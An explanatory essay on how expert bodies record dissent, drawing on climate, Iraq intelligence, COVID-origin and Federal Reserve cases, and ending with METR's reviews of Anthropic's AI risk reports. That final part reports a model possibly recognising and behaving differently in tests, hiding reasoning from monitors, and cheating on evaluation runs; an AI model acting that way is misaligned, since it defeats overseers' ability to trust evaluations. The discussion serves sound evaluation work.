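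We learn much less from it about what happens when an interested party can block a sentence. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the scientists' final draft with the approved summary and count how often the delegates made a finding weaker, stronger or just clearer. A weaker sentence in the summary would not necessarily mean a lower estimate, because the numbers in the chapters might not have changed.

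### The claim of a bias towards caution

Looking beyond sea level, Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and demands stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) had made a similar argument about ice sheets. He accepted that caution has merits, but warned that too much could lock in future disasters.

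Part of the evidence comes from comparing forecasts with outcomes. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. The IPCC's projections also left out potential greenhouse gas emissions from thawing permafrost, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Temperature forecasts, by contrast, were broadly in line with what happened.

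The record is less one-sided than this list suggests. Brysse and colleagues cite an analysis by Roger Pielke Jr. of three earlier IPCC reports. The sea rose faster than two of the reports had forecast, but more slowly than the first report's central forecast, which had also overestimated warming. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least two out of three would be too low half the time. Sea level, ocean heat and melting ice also depend on each other, so errors in all three are not independent evidence.

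The observed rate of sea level rise doesn't yet show that the 2007 range was too low. The IPCC's 2021 report put the rise at 3.7 millimetres a year between 2006 and 2018. A century at that rate would add 37 centimetres, close to the middle of the range. Sea level will exceed the range only if the rise speeds up enough, which depends largely on emissions and on the ice flow that the range left out.

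The interviews provide more direct evidence of a bias. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the figures in IPCC reports. Neil Harris, a contributor to two of those reports, thought each report had given too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities. If they are right, the agreed text differed from what the authors privately believed. But these are two people's recollections, and neither gave private estimates to compare with the published ones.

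Scientists also had reasons to fear raising a false alarm more than missing a real danger. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. In response, a spokesman said that NASA would issue no further press release until it had a complete story to tell. The science behind the warning had been sound, and in 2011 the Arctic did lose about as much ozone as the Antarctic had in some years.

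Brysse and colleagues suspect that this tendency is stronger in groups than in individuals, and they call for more research on it. Their evidence can't yet separate the effect of seeking agreement from the effect of using incomplete models. If every model leaves out fast ice flow, an average of the models leaves it out too. Several AI evaluators might likewise leave the theft of an AI model out of their risk estimates because nobody knows how to calculate that risk. Their combined figure would then treat the risk as zero, whether they negotiated or averaged, unless they labelled the figure as a minimum.

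### What two cases can show about accuracy

The histories are good evidence of how particular mistakes enter an official figure. Livermore inflated its means by asking for two related uncertainties as if they were separate. The IPCC left a poorly understood process out of a headline range. In both cases, someone who could see the components and the assumptions behind them found the problem, which would not have been visible from the final number alone.

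The climate and earthquake assessments are poor evidence about which method of combining estimates is most accurate. To compare methods, we would need to know what the same experts would have produced from the same data using a different method. Nobody collected the IPCC authors' separate estimates before they began drafting, so we can't tell whether their median would have been higher than the published range. Livermore did collect separate estimates, and it later reduced the means from its formula by up to a factor of 30. Nobody yet knows the true earthquake hazard or the sea level in 2100, so we can't check which method was more accurate, even though the IPCC's history seems to count against consensus and Livermore's against mechanical averaging.

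Both cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for something that seemed to go wrong. Suppose official bodies produce 100 estimates, 90 by negotiation and 10 by formula, and 20% of each kind are badly wrong. Historians would find 18 failures by negotiation and only 2 by formula, although the methods were equally reliable. Underestimates that led to disasters would also attract more attention than estimates that were about right or too high. If historians wrote only about those underestimates, negotiation would also appear to be biased towards reassurance.

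A fairer test would start with a complete list of assessments, chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers would record each expert's private estimate, the agreed figure, and the results of several standard formulas, then score them all against the same outcomes. For sea level, they could begin with rates over the next ten years. For reactors, they could use weaker shaking, which happens often enough to count, though accurate estimates of it wouldn't prove that the estimates for rare, destructive earthquakes were right.

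## Intelligence estimates and the use readers make of dissent

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies made a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and several agencies recorded dissents in the text. Inspectors searched the country after the invasion of March 2003 and learned, within about two years of the estimate, which agencies had been right. Nobody can yet check the official figures for sea level in 2100 or for rare earthquakes in this way.

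### How agencies coordinate an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative written judgement that US intelligence agencies make together on a national security question. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how they produce one. A senior official called a National Intelligence Officer sets out the questions and arranges for someone to write a draft. Specialists from each agency comment on it, and representatives then meet to go through the text. A representative who disagrees with a passage can try to persuade the others. If that fails, their agency can write a dissenting footnote, which goes forward with the text. Outside experts normally review the draft before the agency heads approve it.

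The agencies don't vote on the estimates. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for them from 1952 to 1967, explained that each estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who led all the agencies at the time. The agency heads couldn't outvote him, but they could dissent in footnotes. A Director of National Intelligence now has this role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the law calls for alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", which leaves some discretion to the National Intelligence Council, the body that manages the estimates.

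An intelligence estimate is a negotiated text that records dissent in footnotes, but the footnotes include only the disagreements that remain after negotiation. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* lists compromise and gridlock among the risks of coordination. If an agency accepts a vaguer sentence to avoid a footnote, readers of the estimate can't see the agency's original view.

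### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

Senators began asking for an estimate on 9 September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise a war. Such estimates typically take three to six months, but the agencies approved this one on 1 October. The officers in charge assembled much of the text from earlier papers, held one all-day meeting with the agencies' analysts, and skipped the outside review. The council's vice chairman later told Senate staff that outside experts would only have been "an amen chorus".

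Most agencies judged that Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy about 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it for a bomb. The Energy Department, which has the government's main experts on nuclear technology, thought they were probably for artillery rockets.

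Both sides could point to measurements. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used tubes of exactly these dimensions in its rockets. Senate staff later compared those rocket tubes with two centrifuge designs, named after the engineers Jesse Beams and Gernot Zippe:

| Tube | Length | Outer diameter | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi rocket | 900 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Beams centrifuge | About 900 mm | 76.2 mm | 3.2 mm |
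| Zippe centrifuge | 332 mm | 76.2 mm | 1 mm |

The tubes somewhat resembled the Beams design, but according to the Energy Department, nobody had ever linked Beams centrifuges together to enrich uranium. The tubes' walls were about three times too thick for the Zippe design. The CIA's chart in the estimate listed the Zippe design's walls as up to 2.8 mm thick and left out the rocket tubes, so readers couldn't see that the rocket tubes were the closest match. The Energy Department's analysts contacted Zippe himself, who confirmed that the walls in his design were no thicker than 1 mm.

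*Key Judgments* (2002), the opening summary of the U.S. Intelligence Community's estimate, contains three of the dissents below. The fourth is in an annex.

| Agency | Dissent | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Iraq is restarting its nuclear programme, but the tubes are probably not part of it | A sentence in parentheses after the majority's view |
| State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) | The evidence for a restart is not compelling, and the tubes are probably for rockets | A separate statement at the end of the key judgments |
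| Air Force intelligence | Iraq's new drones are mainly for reconnaissance, not for spreading biological agents | A bullet point below the majority's view |
| INR | Claims that Iraq sought uranium in Africa are "highly dubious" | An annex on page 84, although the claims themselves were on page 24 |

A reader who looked up the claims about African uranium would have had to turn another 60 pages to learn that an agency rejected them. Even the dissents in the summary didn't show all the disagreement. An INR analyst who also doubted the majority's view of the drones told Senate staff that the rushed process was probably why INR hadn't joined the Air Force's dissent.

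The phrase "most agencies" concealed a closer split. Four agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges and two did not. But two of the four, the National Security Agency and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, specialised in collecting intercepted communications and satellite images and didn't analyse every kind of evidence. The agencies that did were evenly divided. If every agency in the majority had put the chance of centrifuge use at 85% and both dissenters had put it at 10%, the average would have been 60% for all six agencies but 47.5% for the four that analysed every kind of evidence. If the two collecting agencies mostly relied on the CIA's analysis, their agreement added little information.

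### What the public version left out

On 4 October, three days after the agencies approved the classified estimate, the CIA released an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Its summary closely followed the classified one, with some important differences:

| Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge" that all key parts of the biological weapons programme are active | They are active |
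| The agencies have little specific information on the chemical stockpile, but it is probably 100 to 500 tons | It is probably a few hundred tons |
| The Energy Department disagrees about the tubes | "Some" specialists disagree about the tubes |
| INR finds no compelling case for a nuclear restart | Not mentioned |
| The Air Force disagrees about the drones | Not mentioned, although the paper attributes the majority's view to "most analysts" |

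The officer responsible for the paper told Senate staff that he had avoided "we" for stylistic reasons, since it was unclear who the official author would be. Other officials said that naming the dissenting agencies might have helped Iraq by showing it which cover story Americans would believe. That concern was legitimate, but the paper had already revealed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Leaving out the Energy Department's name mainly kept American readers from learning that the government's nuclear experts were among the doubters.

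Other summaries also omitted the dissents. In December 2002 the CIA wrote what it called a "U.S." analysis of Iraq's latest weapons declaration. It mentioned the tubes and the African uranium without the objections from Energy and INR, and it reached the president before either agency could comment. The Senate Intelligence Committee also found that the Director of Central Intelligence didn't know every agency's view of the tubes until September 2002, so before then he could only have given the president the CIA's view.

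### What the inquiries concluded

In 2004 the Senate committee found that most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. It agreed with INR that the case for a nuclear restart wasn't compelling, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The committee wrote that removing the caveats from the public paper had misrepresented the agencies' views to people who couldn't read the classified version. It blamed groupthink for much of the failure. Analysts had expected to find weapons programmes and treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. The committee believed that more time wouldn't have corrected the fundamental flaws.

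In 2005, after inspectors had finished most of their work, the presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq concluded that the main assessments of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and drones were all wrong. According to the commission, the critical facts about the aluminum tubes "were known or knowable" before the war. The agencies lacked a thorough technical comparison, and agreeing on wording or averaging their opinions could not have provided one.

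Both inquiries reported no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that the Democrats on the Senate committee disagreed. The commission itself described an environment that discouraged scepticism, which could influence an analyst without anyone giving an order.

The dissenters were only partly right. The inspectors found that Iraq hadn't tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Energy was right about the tubes but still believed Iraq was restarting the programme, for other reasons that included the reports about African uranium, some of which were based on forged documents. INR was right to reject those reports, but it believed Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons capabilities. A reader who trusted either agency completely would still have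 overestimated the nuclear programme, though by less than one who trusted the majority.

The key judgments record no dissent on whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. But inspectors found no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one. Much of the evidence about mobile biological laboratories had come from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Unanimity was weak evidence that the agencies were right, because several of them could agree by relying on the same source and the same assumption.

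The case doesn't show that dissenting agencies are usually right, either. Like the climate and earthquake histories, it is well known because something went wrong.

### The origin of COVID-19

In its assessments of how the COVID-19 pandemic began, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out which conclusion each group of agencies favoured and how confident that group was, rather than attaching objections to a majority view. It published a full declassified assessment in October 2021 and a further report in June 2023. The CIA announced a new position in January 2025.

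| Date | Natural infection from an animal | Laboratory-related incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | One agency, later identified as the FBI, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the council | FBI and Energy Department | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025, if no other agency had moved | Four agencies and the council | FBI, Energy Department and CIA | One agency |

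This format shows readers that the CIA moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory origin and that the other agencies didn't necessarily move with it. The CIA had low confidence in its new view and still considered both explanations plausible. The 2023 report also noted that Energy and the FBI had reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Two sound sets of reasons would support the conclusion more strongly than one shared set, but the agencies' reasons may also conflict. Readers can't tell whether they do without seeing them.

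A confidence level describes the evidence for a judgment, not the probability that the judgment is correct. "Low confidence" means the evidence is thin or hard to interpret. Two agencies could both favour a laboratory origin with low confidence while one puts the probability of that origin at 55% and the other at 80%. Readers therefore can't calculate an average probability from the published positions, and counting the agencies on each side would treat a marginal preference like a strong one.

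The 2021 assessment was more useful on how to settle the question. The agencies wrote that they would need to learn either how a person first caught the virus from an animal, or that a laboratory in Wuhan had handled the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. Readers can check new evidence against those two tests.

The US government's more recent public statements have been less balanced. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reports that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, who became Director of National Intelligence in 2025, accused Anthony Fauci, the former presidential medical adviser, of influencing the agencies' work. In July, the White House accused him of promoting a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to the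 Times of Oman. Fauci had rejected an earlier version of this accusation in testimony to Congress in 2024.

If someone did steer the agencies, their positions were less independent than they looked, and readers should give less weight to how many agreed. But that wouldn't show where the virus came from. Because the agencies took separate positions, investigators can still ask which ones changed their views, when, and on what evidence, which a single official conclusion wouldn't let them do.

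### How readers react when experts conflict

Officials may prefer a single conclusion because they expect readers to distrust experts who disagree. Michael Smithson tested this in *Conflict Aversion* (1999) by comparing conflicting estimates with vague ones. Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a model can help with an attack. In one version, one expert says 10% and the other says 40%. In the second version, both say it is between 10% and 40%. The two versions cover about the same range, but the experts agree only in the second.

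Smithson's participants generally preferred experts who agreed on a vague answer to experts who gave precise but conflicting ones. The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good, but people were almost evenly split when it was bad. In both cases, they found the conflicting experts less credible. Estimates of dangerous capabilities concern bad outcomes, so readers may be more willing to use conflicting figures than the general result suggests, even while trusting the experts who gave them less.

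Professionals also react to conflict between experts, but how they react depends on the risk. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Laure Cabantous, Denis Hilton and colleagues asked American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. For floods and hurricanes, the insurers tended to charge more when experts gave conflicting probabilities than when they agreed on a range. For fires, they charged less. A regulator might consider this extra caution about catastrophic risks an advantage.

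Disagreement can also weaken public support for action. In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that reporting even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for a policy. In *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020), which covered 48 experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of disagreement among scientists often had negative effects, such as lower trust, while numerical error ranges had positive effects or none.

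These findings support giving readers numbers, but they aren't a good reason to hide disagreement. If two capable organisations disagree, readers should probably be less confident in either one. Trust helps readers only when it matches how reliable the source is, and most of these experiments measured trust or support rather than whether people reached correct conclusions. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues did measure accuracy, and people judged more accurately after reading both sides. No study has yet compared all three formats on real capability questions whose answers later became known.

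### Do readers simply pick the view they like?

People judge experts partly by whether they agree with them. For *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans descriptions of fictional scientists. Participants were more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when his position matched their cultural outlook. If a report lists a developer's estimate of 10% and an evaluator's estimate of 40%, readers who like the developer may use the first and ignore the second.

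Readers can still pick the estimate they prefer when the parties agree on a range. Nathan Dieckmann, Robin Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in *Seeing What You Want to See* that people's motives and worldviews affected which values they thought most likely within a numerical range. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. If both parties publish "10% to 40%", a reader who settles on the end she prefers may not know that an organisation with better evidence favours the other end.

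Politicians can also choose which view to accept. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research organisation that had publicised the objections to the centrifuge theory, reported that senior US officials first spoke about the tubes as if nobody disagreed, then had to acknowledge the dissent after it became public. The dissent didn't stop them from choosing the view they preferred, but it gave other people a way to challenge that choice.

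Dissent can also mislead by making a small disagreement look large. A report that quotes one critic beside one defender doesn't show whether half the field agrees with the critic or only one person in a hundred. The COVID-19 assessments reduce this problem by counting the agencies on each side. A pooled figure beside the separate estimates would also give a reasonable default to readers who don't want to choose a side.

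### The cost to the dissenter

An agency that breaks with a consensus may come under political pressure. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that the US administration had tried to discredit analysis by the Energy Department, INR and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that several government analysts felt pressure to say nothing in public. Such pressure may explain why the Energy Department rejected the main evidence for a nuclear restart but still accepted that there had been one. The Arms Control Association reports that an Energy analyst told the 2005 commission that the department hadn't wanted to deny a restart before the war. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a senior intelligence officer told the commission that Energy's position had "made sense politically" but not on its substance.

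These accounts suggest that the recorded dissent understated what some of Energy's analysts believed. They don't prove it, because they came after the war, when people had reason to want to appear sceptical. Energy did have other evidence it considered relevant, including Iraq's purchases of magnets and Iraqi scientists' meetings with Saddam Hussein.

The COVID-19 format is probably easier on dissenters because every agency takes a position and none has to object to a finished text. Publishing opinions without names would protect dissenters further, but readers would not learn who dissented, which the public paper on Iraq also left out. A compromise is to describe each anonymous dissenter's expertise, but with only three parties, most readers could guess who it was.

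### Does publicity silence debate?

People may also argue less freely if they know outsiders will read what they say. The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank. It had been recording its meetings, but most members didn't know the staff kept transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

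In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared transcripts from before and after this change in 1993, recording when members voiced disagreement with interest-rate proposals by the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Members became less likely to disagree once they knew the public would eventually read their words. We would expect this if publicity encourages conformity, because a member who worries about her reputation has more to lose from an unusual argument that turns out to be wrong when her words will be published. But the economy and the committee's membership also changed during this period, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate those effects from the effect of publicity.

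Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat took up that problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to analyse what members talked about, and compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with experienced ones. Publicity seemed to make the newer members conform more, but also prepare more thoroughly. A measure of how much members influenced later discussion suggested that the benefit from preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. Neither study showed whether the committee set better interest rates as a result.

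The evidence is also about publishing debates, not conclusions. Before 1993, the committee already published its votes, with the names of dissenters and their reasons. An organiser who worries about conformity can therefore keep the discussion confidential and publish each party's final position. The climate panel's negotiated summary, by contrast, doesn't list each government's preferred wording.

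### Writing a dissent that readers can use

The Iraq and COVID-19 cases suggest that a dissent should contain a position, reasons, a number, and the evidence that would resolve the disagreement.

| Assessment | Position | Reasons | Number | Evidence that would resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy on the tubes, 2002 | Yes | In a text box, not in the key judgments | No | No |
| INR on the nuclear restart, 2002 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
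| COVID-19 origin, 2021 | Yes, for each group | Partly | Confidence levels only | Yes |

Dissenters need to state exactly which claim they reject. Energy rejected a piece of evidence but accepted the conclusion, while INR rejected both, so a reader told only that two agencies dissented would have misunderstood Energy's position. The dissent also has to appear beside the claim it disputes, including in every shorter version. Several analysts told Senate staff that the rushed drafting had hurt the estimate, and one said that many readers never get past the key judgments.

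When a dissent gives reasons, readers can check them instead of deciding whom to trust. The CIA could also cite experts, since the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, had said that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. But its analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets. Readers comparing reputations would have found nuclear experts on one side and rocket experts on the other, but they could have seen from the measurements that the tubes matched the rockets.

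A numerical probability shows how strongly the dissenter disagrees and lets people score the estimate later. INR wrote that Iraq "may" be pursuing a comprehensive nuclear programme but that the evidence was inadequate, which could mean a probability of 10% or 40%. The agencies had done better in December 2001, when they put the chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's biological weapons programme at 40–60% and separately rated the quality of their information as "poor".

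If Energy's dissent had included all four parts, it might have read as follows (the probabilities are invented): "We put the chance that the tubes are for centrifuges at 10%, and the CIA puts it at 85%. The walls are too thick for a practical centrifuge, and the dimensions match rockets that Iraq declared in 1996. The specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq copied would show whether a rocket needs tubes like these." Once inspectors had established that the tubes were for rockets, Energy's Brier score would have been 0.01 and the CIA's 0.72.

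The last sentence of that dissent might have mattered most. The WMD Commission found that, before the agencies wrote the estimate, a CIA officer had suggested obtaining the Italian rocket's specifications. The CIA turned the request down in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges, and it didn't get the specifications until well after the war had begun. If the estimate had named them as the evidence that could resolve the dispute, any senator who read it could have asked for them before voting on the war.

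## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Anthropic and METR publish separate documents, whereas the US intelligence agencies recorded their dissents in a shared text. Anthropic reports on the risks of its own models, and METR then reviews all or part of the report. METR did this five times between October 2025 and November 2026. For two of the reports, METR published both its original criticism and a second review that accounted for Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see how the exchange changed the assessment.

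### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's first risk report covered sabotage risk, the risk that an AI system acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report with and without the passages it planned to remove from the public version. METR asked for more evidence, and both organisations revised their texts several times.

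Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning as they work, so people and monitoring software can check it for bad intentions. Anthropic claimed Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't specified which tasks it meant, and that the claim didn't cover simple thoughts, such as noticing that a situation is a test. In theory, Opus 4 could do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model, so it lowered its confidence only slightly and still agreed the risk was low.

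An internal team at Anthropic also reviewed the report and raised its own doubts. Anthropic believed more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but it published the report and both reviews without waiting for consensus. It largely agreed with the reviewers. It said the exercise had led it to revise its account of how harm might happen and to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be easier to monitor.

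Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed that it was "low". METR may have meant a somewhat higher risk, or it may just have used a shorter phrase. Readers can't tell which, because neither organisation gave a probability.

### Separate ratings for the argument and the conclusion

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives each major claim up to three ratings. The rigour rating covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. The information rating covers whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and left out nothing it could easily have added. The agreement rating covers whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

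METR called a problem "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it made METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. It didn't call any problem critical. These are its ratings for the main conclusion and the four claims behind it:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
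| Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| Its limited ability to plan and to reason in secret makes ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

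METR accepted the conclusion but doubted much of the case for it, which readers could not have learned from the last column of the first row alone. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial tests and might behave differently in them. METR had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its time-horizon tests, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. These failures were not severe, but Anthropic's tests had missed some of them, so METR thought the tests might have missed others.

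METR was also reassured that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came from outside the report, and a developer can't have such evidence when deciding whether to release a model. The ratings for rigour are therefore more useful than the ratings for agreement when judging how far to trust Anthropic's next pre-release assessment.

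### Evidence that Anthropic sent privately

METR asked Anthropic for clarification on more than two dozen points, and some of the answers changed its opinion. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for rewards that might teach a model to seek power. METR first considered the lack of information about this scan a significant issue. Anthropic then sent more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Its staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the issue to minor.

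Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so. In another answer, the company told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

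In both cases, new information gave METR good reason to change its view. But Anthropic didn't include all of it in its report, so readers have to rely on METR's descriptions.

### Why METR published two reviews

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. The March version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists nine issues that METR removed in response: two significant, six minor, and one already resolved in private correspondence.

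Most of these nine issues were about Anthropic's argument. METR had asked Anthropic to explain the reasoning behind two sentences, to separate two claims it had treated as one, and to say which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR had also objected that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the main source of misalignment, when other stages of training could cause it too. Only one of the nine clearly disappeared because Anthropic had added a missing fact, that Opus 4.6 had performed poorly on a certain test.

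The revisions led METR to change its ratings for only one of 15 claims, the one about training. METR raised its rating for rigour to "sufficient" and its rating for agreement to "agree". Its view of the overall risk stayed the same, and so did its two major objections, which concerned the tests for misalignment and the weak evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

One sentence became weaker for a different reason, or possibly several. In the February review, METR wrote that the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 "are significant enough" that the older model's good behaviour gave little assurance about the newer one. In March it wrote "plausibly significant enough", although it no longer described its own measurements as "very uncertain". METR reports that it rephrased one minor issue on this subject to reveal less of what Anthropic had told it in confidence. It doesn't quote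 the change, so we can't be sure that METR added "plausibly" for that reason.

METR published both reviews and recommended the first, because it covered the report "as originally received". If METR had published only the second, readers would have seen a better argument with fewer objections, and might have assumed Anthropic had produced it without help. The first review is also a better guide to reports that no outsider has reviewed.

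### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next review covered the risk that AI could automate scientific research and speed it up dangerously. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to show what Opus 4.6 couldn't do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

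The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people chose a higher answer, and Anthropic asked only those five what they had meant.

| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
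| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic said that the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It summarised the survey by writing, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the summary was inaccurate and that Anthropic should have reported 15 answers below 50% and one person who didn't answer directly.

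METR had made the same mistake in its March review of the sabotage report, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned of the missing answer only because Anthropic later sent it more details about the follow-up. Across all the reviews, this is the clearest case of an exchange making a published statement more accurate.

Following up with only one side can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose two of the 11 people who gave the lowest answer had also misunderstood the question, and would have chosen "likely" if someone had explained it. Nobody followed up with the 11, so those mistakes would have stayed in the results while Anthropic corrected mistakes on the other side. The five may also have felt pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*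 reports no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on them, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. METR rated the problem as minor.

METR considered the answer options a bigger problem. Fifteen people who all answer "below 50%" might each think the chance is 1%, which would support Anthropic's conclusion, or 49%, which wouldn't. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage. It also doubted that employees' answers would be well calibrated.

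Other parts of the survey may have nudged people towards low answers. Employees read at the start that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level in the company's policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample was also small. Even if 15 randomly chosen researchers all gave the lowest answer, up to 18% of Anthropic's researchers might disagree with them (at 95% confidence, because 0.82¹⁵ is about 5%).

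The median answer was "below 50%" both before and after the follow-up, but the number of people reported as disagreeing fell from five out of 16 to none. Anthropic could have avoided most of the criticism by publishing the table above in its risk report. It had given the first answers in the model's system card, but someone who read only the risk report's summary would have thought that the staff were unanimous.

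### Agreeing with a conclusion on other evidence

Apart from the survey, METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR answered that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, research could progress several times faster with people still choosing its direction.

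| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

METR could agree with the last claim without accepting the step before it because it had other evidence. The public had used Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible reports that it had largely automated any dangerous field of science. METR had also run its own tests, and Anthropic had privately sent it further data and examples of the model's mistakes. If METR had had only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

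METR again wrote two reviews. In the original, it rated the miscounted survey answer as a significant problem with Anthropic's information. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence. It mentioned the error only in a footnote and an appendix, and raised no issue in the summary with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. METR recommended the original here too. Both versions are accurate, but the updated one describes the quality of the corrected report, while the original describes how reliable Anthropic's reporting was before anyone checked it.

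### The August 2026 report and an agreed summary

In its next risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models.

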